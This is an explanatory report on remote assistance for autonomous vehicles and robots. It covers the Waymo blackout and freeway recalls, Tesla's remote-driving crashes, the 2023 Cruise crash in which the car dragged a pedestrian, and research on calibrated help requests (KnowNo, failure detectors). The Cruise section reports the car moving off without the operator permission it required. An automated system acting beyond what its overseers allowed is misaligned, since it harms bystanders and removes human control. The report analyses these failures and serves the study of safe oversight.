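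Marking the blackout region increases the driving time between requests, which is the change that sharply reduced the queue wait in the example. But somebody has to recognise the blackout and mark its boundaries correctly. If the marked region includes streets that still have power, a car there is more likely to mistake a working signal that looks dark for one that has lost power.

Waymo also said it could bring in more staff during major incidents, but would not say how many. It promised an open line of communication for large events. A California law now requires a person to answer first responders within 30 seconds. The fire and emergency departments wanted their "avoid the area" messages to go straight into Waymo's software, but Waymo would not commit to that at the hearing.

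In San Francisco's next big test, on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge and blocked it for hours, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026). Dark traffic signals were not involved this time. By the end of the show, robotaxis had stopped in traffic lanes and trapped the city's shuttle buses behind them. Several robotaxis ran out of battery and crews towed them away, The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports.

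Waymo has not said how many requests its cars sent that night or how quickly agents answered, so it is unclear whether it ran short of agents again. Agents would have been unable to fix much of the trouble anyway, because they can suggest a path only if there is one and can't help a car with a flat battery. Sam Gebler, the president of the local firefighters' union, said that the cars sometimes travel in a long line, and that when the one in front gets confused, the rest get stuck too.

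Waymo pointed out that it had served other big events, including World Cup matches, without such problems. Lurie still asked the state to make companies prove they can handle large crowds before they deploy their cars. City agencies had already asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them. Tying the plans to fleet size seems sensible, since a fleet five times as large would send about five times as many requests in the same blackout.

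By November, Waymo was suspending service earlier, as Koopman had recommended. When heavy rain flooded streets on 18 November, Waymo had already reduced its fleet, and it paused service around 11 am. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that was disabled elsewhere. Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 am, before the next storm arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026).

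Suspending service early costs Waymo some fares and leaves passengers to find another way home, but it keeps the cars off the road. Early suspension depends on a forecast, however, and an earthquake, San Francisco's worst foreseeable emergency, would come without one. Koopman called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out the traffic signals and the wireless network in the same minute, while the whole fleet was on the road, and leave remote agents unable to reach the cars.

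## Driving a car from a distance

When remote advice doesn't get a stuck Waymo car moving, someone has to go to it, as crews did during the San Francisco blackout. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a robotaxi themselves at up to 10 mph. The company told lawmakers that this allows it to "promptly move a vehicle that may be in a compromising position" without waiting for help to reach the car, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). The German company Vay has people drive empty cars through ordinary city traffic from miles away.

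A remotely driven car can carry out its driver's mistakes unchecked, whereas a Waymo car first checks a suggested path against its own sensors. The remote driver also sees a slightly delayed picture, which matters more at higher speeds.

### How Tesla and Vay use remote drivers

Tesla's robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, each with an employee aboard called a safety monitor. The company started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, as the newsletter Motorhead noted in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (2026). Tesla opened small services in Dallas and Houston in April. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) cites a June count of about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston. Tesla now offers rides around the clock in every city it serves, according to *Tesla's Cybercab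 Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026).

In September 2026 Tesla added the Cybercab, which NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes as having no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. This makes remote driving more important to the company, because a police officer can't get in and drive a Cybercab out of the way, as one did with a Waymo car at the scene of a shooting. If the software doesn't move the car, the choice is largely between a remote driver and a tow truck.

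Vay has run a commercial service in Las Vegas since January 2024. A customer orders a car with an app, and a remote driver delivers it using the car's cameras and other sensors. The customer then drives the car and pays for the time spent driving. Afterward, a remote driver takes the car to the next customer, according to Popular Science's *What is teledriving?* Vay (2026) reports that it had 175 cars on the road and had passed 60,000 rides by the end of April 2026.

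A person drives Vay's cars whenever they move, so the cars never escalate a problem. Vay can have fewer remote drivers than cars because customers do much of the driving. Suppose a remote driver takes ten minutes to deliver each car and the customer keeps it for 40. Each car then needs a remote driver for a fifth of the time. If each remote driver were busy 70% of the time, 175 cars in constant use would need 50 remote drivers on duty, or one for every 3.5 cars, compared with one agent for every 43 cars at Waymo.

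### A takeover, step by step

In May 2026 a Tesla Model Y stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston and needed help getting out. According to Tesla's short account, quoted by Electrek, a remote operator took over and the car went onto a grassy slope, where it was moving at 2 mph when it hit a tree stump hidden in the grass. The crash damaged the car slightly and hurt nobody.

First, the car stops or slows down. The Houston car had already stopped, which is the easiest case because the operator can study the scene for as long as needed. If a car is still moving when it sends its request, the operator has to do everything else while the scene changes. The car can also stop somewhere with no good way out.

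Video reaches the operator over a mobile network and may arrive late or lack detail. A camera also can't show what is behind tall grass, whereas somebody standing on the road in Houston could have walked over and looked.

A remote operator who takes over a car has to understand the scene without having seen how the car got there. The operator also has to rely on a screen to notice slopes or soft ground that a driver in the seat would feel. In January 2026, a safety monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation. A remote operator took over the stopped car and drove it straight ahead at about 9 mph into a temporary barricade at a construction site, scraping the front left wing and tyre. The damage suggests that the operator either misjudged the car's width or didn't notice the barricade.

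When the operator takes control, it must be clear whether the operator or the software is responsible for braking, or neither may brake. Tesla's crash reports are confusing on this point because, according to Motorhead, their narratives describe a person driving but they list the automated system as "verified engaged". The operator must also decide when to give up. In Houston, the car left the road and the operator kept trying to recover it until it hit the stump. Stopping on the grass and sending someone would have been slower but would have avoided the crash.

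Finally, the operator returns control to the software, which has to work out where the car is and find an acceptable route. If the operator does this too early, the car may get stuck again a few metres further on, and if traffic is approaching, it may have to react at once to a scene it had just failed to handle.

### Delay and distance

Remote driving adds two delays to a driver's normal reaction time. The video takes time to reach the operator, and the command takes time to reach the car. The distance the car covers before it responds is:

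distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

This table assumes a total delay of half a second, a reaction time of one second, and firm braking on a dry road (7 metres per second squared).

| Speed | Distance due to the delay | Distance due to the reaction | Total before the brakes act | Total to a standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mph | 0.4 m | 0.9 m | 1.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 mph | 2.2 m | 4.5 m | 6.7 m | 8.1 m |
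| 30 mph | 6.7 m | 13.4 m | 20 m | 33 m |

At 10 mph, the car travels about half its length during the delay. At 30 mph, it travels more than its full length, which could easily decide whether it hits a pedestrian. The one-second reaction time is also optimistic, because it suits a driver who is already watching the road. If the car is moving, each extra second that a newly connected operator spends working out the scene adds 4.5 metres at 10 mph and 13.4 metres at 30 mph.

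Delay makes steering harder as well. A remote driver who turns the wheel sees no effect for half a second, may turn it further, and then has to correct a turn that is too sharp. At walking pace the driver can move a little and wait to see the result, as early operators of remote machines did, but in traffic there is no time to wait.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies how long a signal takes to travel between their cars and their remote staff. A dash means the senator's report gives no figure.

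| Company | Average delay, one way | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the United States | 150 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | declined to give one | declined to give one |
| Tesla | declined to give one | declined to give one |

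Waymo's figure for staff abroad gives a round-trip delay of half a second, as assumed in the calculation above. Waymo told the senator that distance matters less than the quality of the network, and his office replied that the company's own figures undermine this. Both are partly right, because distance explains about half of the extra 100 milliseconds. Light in a fibre-optic cable needs at least 55 milliseconds to travel the roughly 11,000 kilometres from San Francisco to Manila.

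The senator's office cites a 2019 conference paper by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: the holy grail to solve problems of automated driving? Sure, but latency matters*, for the claim that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. If this limit refers to the round trip, only May Mobility's average is clearly below it, and Waymo's American staff are right at it. But the limit is hard to apply without a speed, because in 300 milliseconds a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and four metres at 30 mph.

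Most of the delays in the table also do little harm, because the remote staff only give advice, usually to a car that has stopped. The senator's office acknowledges that nobody has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. The most important missing figure is Tesla's, because its remote staff do drive the cars.

### Crashes with a remote driver at the wheel

American companies that operate automated driving systems must report their crashes to NHTSA. Until May 2026, Tesla had the narratives in all its reports redacted as confidential business information. When it released 17 of them, two described a remote operator driving the car, including the one about the crash into the barricade.

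The other happened in Austin in July 2025, after a car stopped on the right-hand side of a street and wouldn't go forward. The safety monitor requested help, and a remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left across the street, drove up the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, which places the monitors in the passenger seat. Other accounts put them behind the wheel, where a monitor might have been able to stop the car with the brake pedal.

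Delay may have contributed to this crash. With the timings assumed earlier, a car at 8 mph travels 5.4 metres before it responds. If the operator noticed the problem when the car was halfway across a street nine metres wide, the car would have reached the far kerb before the brakes acted. Delay almost certainly had little to do with the Houston crash, where the car was moving at walking pace and the operator couldn't see the stump.

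Two of Tesla's 17 early crashes involved a remote driver. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, attributes eight of the others to other road users and seven to contact made while the car drove itself. A remote driver was therefore involved in two of the nine crashes in which the Tesla was not simply hit by someone else.

By late November, the newsletter Motorhead had counted 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes, five of which happened while a remote operator was driving. In four of those five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. Motorhead found no such crashes in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021, as one would expect, since their staff don't drive the cars remotely.

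The reports are also easy to misread. In two of the five, Tesla did not mark a remote operator in the field that records who was driving, so readers can learn that one was involved only from the narrative. Electrek found that the Houston report was the first in which Tesla marked a remote operator in that field, so an earlier search by that field would have found no such crashes.

Electrek also observes that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, and Loynds repeats the point. This is true, but it doesn't show how risky remote driving is, because interventions that go well don't produce crash reports. Tesla doesn't publish how many times its staff have driven cars remotely. Five crashes would be an alarming 1% if they had done it 500 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done it 50,000 times.

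The mileage suggests that remote drivers crashed more often per mile than the fleet as a whole. Three of the five remote-driving crashes happened after Tesla began removing its safety monitors. From then until the end of September, its driverless cars covered nearly 2 million miles and had 24 crashes of all kinds. If remote drivers crashed as often per mile as the whole fleet, and their three crashes are among the 24, they would have driven about an eighth of the distance, or 250,000 miles. At 10 mph this would take 25,000 hours, or four people driving day and night for more than eight months. That much remote driving is hard to believe when the tool is for moving stuck cars and the fleet had about 26 active vehicles in June.

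So Tesla's remote drivers very probably crash more often per mile than its software does. The comparison puts them at a disadvantage, because they drive only where the software could not continue, and a cramped dead end has more kerbs and stumps per mile than an open road. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a person at the controls makes the car safer.

### Slow recovery and moving traffic

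The case for slow remote driving is that leaving a stuck car in the road is often worse. After the ambulance delay in San Francisco, a few scraped bumpers seem acceptable when a remote driver can clear a junction in a minute. A car at 10 mph has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 30 mph, and the worst known result of the three crashes described here is one minor injury.

Limiting a car's speed does more to reduce the damage from a crash than to prevent one. The Houston car hit the stump at 2 mph, no faster than Waymo's tool moves a stopped car out of traffic. Waymo's tool keeps the wheels at a fixed angle, which leaves the operator less room for error but would also leave a car stuck in many dead ends.

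As another protection, the vehicle's software can check what the remote driver does. Kodiak, a maker of self-driving trucks, uses Vay's steering wheel and screens for low-speed problems such as construction zones. The remote driver indicates where the truck should go, and Kodiak's software keeps running its checks. "It's not a direct system where you just turn the steering wheel," Kodiak's chief technology officer, Andreas Wendel, said in an article by EVMagz.

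A check like this might well have stopped the Tesla before it reached the fence, but probably not before it hit a stump hidden from the cameras. The check could also keep the remote driver from freeing a stuck car. The software calls for help when it finds no acceptable way forward, so if it applies the same standards to the remote driver, it may block every way out. A useful compromise is to let the remote driver override some rules, such as the one against crossing a painted line, while the software still blocks commands to drive into anything solid.

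Remote driving helps less when many cars stop at once. If moving a car takes three minutes and answering a car's question takes 30 seconds, an operator can move 20 cars an hour or answer questions from 120. If the cars have lost their connection, as they probably did in Wuhan, nobody can drive them remotely.

The risk of losing the connection is also the strongest argument against relying on a remote driver in moving traffic, where braking may not be enough, as it would be on an empty dead-end road. If a car at 30 mph takes half a second to detect that the signal is lost, it travels 6.7 metres with nobody driving. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars typically pull off the road when they can't reach remote staff in time. The office points out that this assumes the car can do so without help, and a car that has just called a remote driver may be in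 a situation its software can't handle.

Vay shows that remote driving in city traffic is possible. However, its drivers control the car from the start of each trip, so they don't have to take over suddenly from software, and there is no passenger aboard. Its record is also too short to show whether serious crashes are more or less common than with a driver in the seat. If the remote part of each ride averages two miles, 60,000 rides come to 120,000 miles, about what an American motorist drives in nine years. Because Vay's cars have no automated driving system, their crashes would presumably not appear in the federal reports that revealed Tesla's.

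## Cars that did not know they needed help

The Tesla that hit a tree stump in Houston had stopped and got help before the crash. But if a robot's software doesn't detect a problem, it doesn't call anyone and the robot usually keeps going, so even an excellent team of remote operators can't help.

Suppose a robot left alone would mishandle E situations. Its software recognises a share d of them in time to call, and operators answer a share w of those calls wrongly. The number that still go wrong is:

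failures = E × (1 − d) + E × d × w

If cars need help in 100 situations and recognise 90% of them, and operators are wrong 1% of the time, 10.9 situations go wrong on average, ten of them because the car did not call for help. Halving the operators' error rate lowers the total only to about 10.5, while raising the recognised share to 95% lowers it to about six.

The formula also assumes that the robot does no harm before the operator can act. In 2023 a robotaxi in San Francisco contacted its remote staff within seconds of a collision, but by then it had started moving again with a pedestrian underneath it.

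### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had run driverless taxis in San Francisco since 2021. Most of the public evidence about its worst crash comes from a regulatory filing by Cruise (2024), which contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise commissioned both reports, and Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, advises readers to assume that they show the company in the best possible light.

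At 9.29 pm, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side on a green light. A woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

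| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | On the road | In the Cruise car's software |
|---|---|---|
| −4.8 | The woman is about to stop in front of the Nissan | Predicts crossing paths for the two, but does not consider that they might collide |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph | Predicts that neither will enter the car's lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the lane, 6.5 metres from the point of impact | Tracks her only intermittently |
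| −0.25 | The car is travelling at 19.1 mph | Detects "occupied space" and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph | Records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath | Finds its position unacceptable for a stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off and drags her | Carries out a pullover |
| 5.8 | One rear wheel is out of step with the others | Registers a fault and begins to stop |
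| 8.8 | The car stops for good | – |

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. It also calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she landed in its lane, about half a second earlier than it did. Koopman is more critical of the car because it had sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, having predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

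The dragging had a different cause. The car's software worked out where it had been hit from the last tracked positions of nearby objects. By then the woman was so close that the laser scanners could detect only her raised leg, which stuck out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact triggered a milder response, pulling over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but it moved because its map mislabelled the lane's edge.

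Better recognition of pedestrians would not have changed this response, because after a collision the software already treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as a possible person. The car drove off even though its own rules classed the impact as possibly involving a person. Exponent wrote that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

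Cruise had designed the pullover to bring its cars to a minimal risk condition away from traffic. That normally reduces risk, but here the software was choosing a safe place to stop as if nobody were under the car. The car moved about six metres (20 feet) at up to 7.7 mph. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault behind any of this, so the car's checks on its own parts had nothing to detect until the woman's legs interfered with a rear wheel. Without that interference, the car might have kept looking for a stopping place for up to 30 metres.

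### What the remote staff saw

The car connected to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona within five seconds of the impact. One operator saw "ped flung onto hood of AV" and could hear the bumps, according to a Cruise employee's interview notes, and another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Neither operator spoke to Quinn Emanuel.

If the remote operators connected five seconds in, the car had already been dragging her for about three seconds and would stop within another four. Their video was also slightly delayed. An operator who understood the scene at once might have shortened the dragging a little, but could not have prevented it. To prevent it, the car would have had to stay still until somebody had looked, as Koopman recommends after any detected collision. According to the NTSB, the Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica did this, staying in its lane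 until a remote agent directed it to the kerb.

A car that has just hit something should stay where it is, even if it blocks the lane, until it is clear what it hit. This seems to conflict with Smith's complaint about robotaxis that wait in live traffic lanes, but a car that is only confused should leave the junction if it safely can. Koopman suggests that criticism of Cruise for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make its cars pull over so quickly.

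Remote staff could still have helped after the car stopped. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services. A bystander called them within two minutes. When the responders arrived, they used the car's communication link to ask the remote staff to keep it where it was.

### What followed for Cruise

The woman survived with serious injuries. A Cruise manager worked out from data at the remote assistance centre that the car had moved with her underneath, and told colleagues at 3.45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators that day. In those meetings, Cruise's staff tried to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted it in several meetings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had dragged her. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude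 to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise halted driverless service everywhere and recalled the software in 950 cars. According to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the defective software could make a car try to pull over when it should have stayed still. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

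### How often Cruise's cars used remote help

A month after the crash, the New York Times reported that Cruise's staff intervened to help its cars every 2.5 to 5 miles and the company had 1.5 operations workers for each car. Vogt replied on the internet forum Hacker News that remote staff assisted the cars 2 to 4% of the time. A spokesperson then told CNBC that a car started a remote session every four to five miles.

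These figures are compatible because they measure different things. According to Vogt, the newspaper's mileage figure counted every session a car started, including many the car resolved before a person looked at them. His own percentage was the share of driving time spent in sessions. At an assumed average speed of 10 mph, a session every 4.5 miles is one every 27 minutes, and 3% of that is about 49 seconds, a believable length for a session. The figure of 1.5 workers per car covered operations staff in general, while Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

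In the crash on 2 October, the car moved without waiting for the operator's permission it needed. None of the published figures could have revealed that weakness. It is a different worry from that of the critics, who took the frequent sessions as evidence that the cars weren't really autonomous.

### Waymo cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 began with 13 incidents in the spring. According to a federal filing reported by The Washington Times (2026), its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones around Phoenix once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, and seven cars drove between lane-closure cones in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said of the car, "It went through the cones and then sped up straight away" (ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026)).

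Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Sometimes the software failed to recognise the construction zone. At other times it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, so the car may have detected the cones and still driven past them. In a separate recall filed in May, Waymo reported that cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane on a faster road (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). A robot can therefore detect a hazard and still fail without calling for help, if its software settles on the wrong response.

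Waymo began installing corrected software on 16 June, according to the recall listing *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), but closed-lane incidents continued. Its cars had eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026).

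The next day, highway patrol officers were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared. A Waymo car edged towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitated. The officers closed the gap, and the car rejoined the line, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*.

Neither Waymo nor the regulators appear to have said whether any of these cars called for help, or what remote staff did. The cars in the closed lanes probably didn't call before they went in, since Waymo's first recall described cars that drove through such zones "at speed", and a car waiting for an answer would normally slow down or stop. The car on Interstate 280 is harder to judge because it hesitated, possibly to wait for advice. An agent might even have suggested the gap, as an agent wrongly cleared the car in Austin to pass a school bus.

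A request for help would also have been less useful on a freeway than on a city street. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres a second, so it would travel 145 metres while waiting five seconds for an answer. The software would have to detect its uncertainty well before the first cone, or slow down sharply in fast traffic while it waited.

The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo then stopped freeway driving in all five areas where it had allowed it: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second freeway halt of the year.

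Waymo also filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, which Waymo had fixed in software before it filed. The other concerns closed freeway lanes. As of 30 November, Waymo had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime, Rivers reported. Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

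### Waymo's crash record

On average, Waymo's cars crash much less than human drivers. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles driven up to the end of June and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large for the freeway incidents to cast much doubt on it.

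Waymo's safety record also gives little reason to doubt that the incidents were serious, because a fault could put road workers in serious danger and barely change the average. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had 180. If all 13 spring incidents had injured somebody, Waymo's total would have been 193, which is 81% fewer than human drivers instead of 82%.

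The record is also weaker evidence on freeways and deaths. Most of the miles were presumably on city streets, since Waymo allowed freeway driving in only a few areas. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a confident comparison. A car that hits someone in a work zone at freeway speed may well kill them. California's order seems a reasonable response, because it took the cars off freeways and left them on city streets, where they have most of their good record.

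When a car fails without calling for help, the mistake is also harder to contain than a single driver's, because every car in the fleet runs much the same software and can repeat it at the same set of cones. In Phoenix, five separate incidents happened in one day. An alert for surges in help requests, like the one Waymo built after the San Francisco blackout, would miss cars that drive into a closed lane without sending any.

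## Experiments on when a robot should ask for help

A robot can fail to ask for help it needs, as when a Waymo car drives into a closed freeway lane without calling anyone. It can also ask when it could have managed alone. If every car asked about every traffic cone, few would enter a closed lane, but the remote agents would fall behind, as they did during San Francisco's blackout. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off for robots that explore tunnels and disaster sites. Too many requests overload the operator, while late requests waste time and can leave the robot in a state it can't recover from.

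### The ask-or-act rule

A simple rule balances the two errors. The robot should ask when

p × C > a

The robot should ask for help whenever p is above a / C, where p is the chance that it will go wrong if it acts alone, C is the loss from that error, and a is the loss from asking, which includes the operator's time and the robot's wait.

Suppose each question the linen cart sends costs the hospital $1. If the worst the cart can do is tear a $20 plastic sheet, it should ask when the chance of tearing it is above 5%. If a patient might be standing behind the sheet, and hitting the patient would cost $100,000, the cart should ask when the chance of doing so is above one in 100,000. A single confidence threshold, like the one on the parcel-picking arms, works well only where all mistakes cost about the same.

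The rule also assumes that the operator is always right. If the operator gives a wrong answer with probability q, asking lowers the chance of an error only from p to q, and the rule becomes (p − q) × C > a. A robot that is less likely to be wrong than its operator shouldn't ask, however serious an error would be.

Estimating p is the hard part. CoBot, the Carnegie Mellon escort robot, could estimate its chance of driving down a corridor successfully from how certain its position estimate was. A neural network also produces numbers that look like probabilities, but it may assign 95% to answers that are right only 70% of the time. Much of the research since 2023 has tried to make these numbers reliable enough to act on.

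### KnowNo and conformal prediction

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for robots that use a language model to plan. In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when the counter holds a plastic bowl and a metal one.

The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The software then gives the model the list as a multiple-choice question and reads the probability the model assigns to each letter. Comparing single letters is fairer than comparing whole sentences, because a sentence's probability tends to fall as words are added.

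Suppose the model gives 0.6 to the plastic bowl and 0.3 to the metal one. The robot has to decide whether 0.3 is high enough to take seriously. KnowNo settles this with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases:

1. People collect 400 situations and mark the right option in each.
2. For each situation, the software computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option. A high score means that the model thought the right option unlikely.
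3. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For an error target of 15%, it multiplies 401 by 0.85, which gives 340.85, rounds up, and takes the 341st smallest score.
4. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option in a new situation to which the model gives at least 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

Both bowls pass this cut-off, so the robot asks which one the person means. If the metal bowl had scored only 0.1, the plastic bowl would have been the only option left, and the robot would have put it in the microwave without asking.

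The method works because a new situation of the same kind as the 400 is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 places in the ranking. Its score is therefore no higher than the 341st in at least 341 cases out of 401, or just over 85%. In those cases the right option is kept, and either it is the only one left or the operator can choose it. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to hold. A worse model leaves more options to choose from, so the robot asks more often. In the kitchen scenarios, the robot asked 67% of the time with Google's PaLM-2L model and would have asked 86% of the time with the weaker GPT-3.5.

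The guarantee holds only on average, both over possible choices of the 400 situations and over the tasks the robot later faces. An unlucky choice of situations can produce a cut-off that misses the target, so Ren and colleagues used a stricter cut-off that meets it with 99% probability. By their formula, this cut-off would be about the 357th score instead of the 341st. But it doesn't stop errors from clustering on particular kinds of task. A robot that is right 85% of the time overall might be right 95% of the time about drinks and 50% of the time about microwaves.

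The guarantee also requires new situations to resemble the 400 used for calibration, so it wouldn't cover a robot calibrated in an office kitchen and then used in a hospital. Unlike the ask-or-act rule, KnowNo doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be, so putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as choosing the wrong fizzy drink. A developer could calibrate dangerous tasks separately with a lower error target. That seems practical for simple tasks, since labelling 400 single-step situations took about an hour and a half.

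Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo in simulation and on real robots, and the table gives two of the real-robot tests. "Simple Set" is a cruder method that adds options, most probable first, until their total probability passes a limit. The researchers tuned this limit so that Simple Set would produce the same share of correct plans as KnowNo.

| | Sorting toy food (several steps) | Kitchen tasks (one step) |
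|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plans with KnowNo | 76% | 87% |
| Completed tasks with KnowNo | 74% | 76% |
| Completed tasks with no help | 38% | 51% |
| Trials in which KnowNo asked | 92% | 67% |
| Trials in which Simple Set asked | 100% | 81% |

KnowNo's plans met both targets, but the robot completed only 76% of its tasks in the kitchen, because the guarantee covers the choice of plan and not the arm's ability to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person always answers correctly, but the agent in Austin misjudged the school bus. The robots asked for help very often, partly because the researchers had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous. A robot that asks in 92% of trials saves its operator little work, even if it asks less often than the alternative.

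### Detecting a failure before it happens

KnowNo asks for help before the robot moves, so it can't detect that the gripper is about to miss the bowl. This has become a bigger problem as more robots run on *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These models can attempt almost any task but often fail at new ones. *SAFE* (2025) cites success rates of 80–90% on tasks from the model's training and 30–60% on others.

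*SAFE* also found that when a robot is failing, these models' internal signals move into much the same region whether the robot is dropping a pot or missing a cup. A small second network can learn to recognise that region and give the robot a running failure score. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or a person takes over. The threshold comes from a form of conformal prediction applied to successful runs, which limits how often a successful run sets off a false alarm but not how many failures the detector misses.

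In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to limit both errors. They trained their detector, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the mistake became visible, so that it would learn what precedes a failure rather than what a dropped bowl looks like. They then compared ways of setting its threshold in 14 simulated experiments that divided tasks differently into familiar and new ones. The table shows the results when they aimed for at most 20% false alarms. A failure counts as caught only if the alarm came no later than the mistake.

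| How the threshold was set | Tasks | Failures caught in time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| From successful runs only | Familiar | 73% | 19% |
| From successful runs only | New | 62% | 37% |
| To limit both errors | Familiar | 58% | 10% |
| To limit both errors | New | 37% | 16% |

The standard method stayed within the permitted false-alarm rate on familiar tasks but produced nearly twice that rate on new ones. The stricter method kept false alarms under 20% on average, though not in every experiment, and missed most failures on new tasks. In seven of the 14 experiments it gave no threshold because it couldn't certify one, which is useful for a developer to know before deploying the robot.

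The ask-or-act rule can be used to choose between the two thresholds. Suppose a robot attempts 100 new tasks and would fail at half of them. With the standard threshold, it catches 31 failures and raises about 19 false alarms. With the stricter one, it catches about 18 failures and raises eight false alarms. The standard threshold therefore prevents around 12 more failures but leads to about 23 more requests, which is worthwhile if a failure is more than twice as bad as a request. The comparison is rough because the stricter figures come only from the seven experiments that produced a threshold. It also assumes that the operator can always rescue the robot.

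Failures were harder to catch on a real robot arm. At false-alarm rates up to 40%, VLA-TuG caught an average of only 26% of failures in time on new tasks, about the same as the best version of *SAFE*. This figure is uncertain because the calibration data included only 12 to 14 successful runs at a time.

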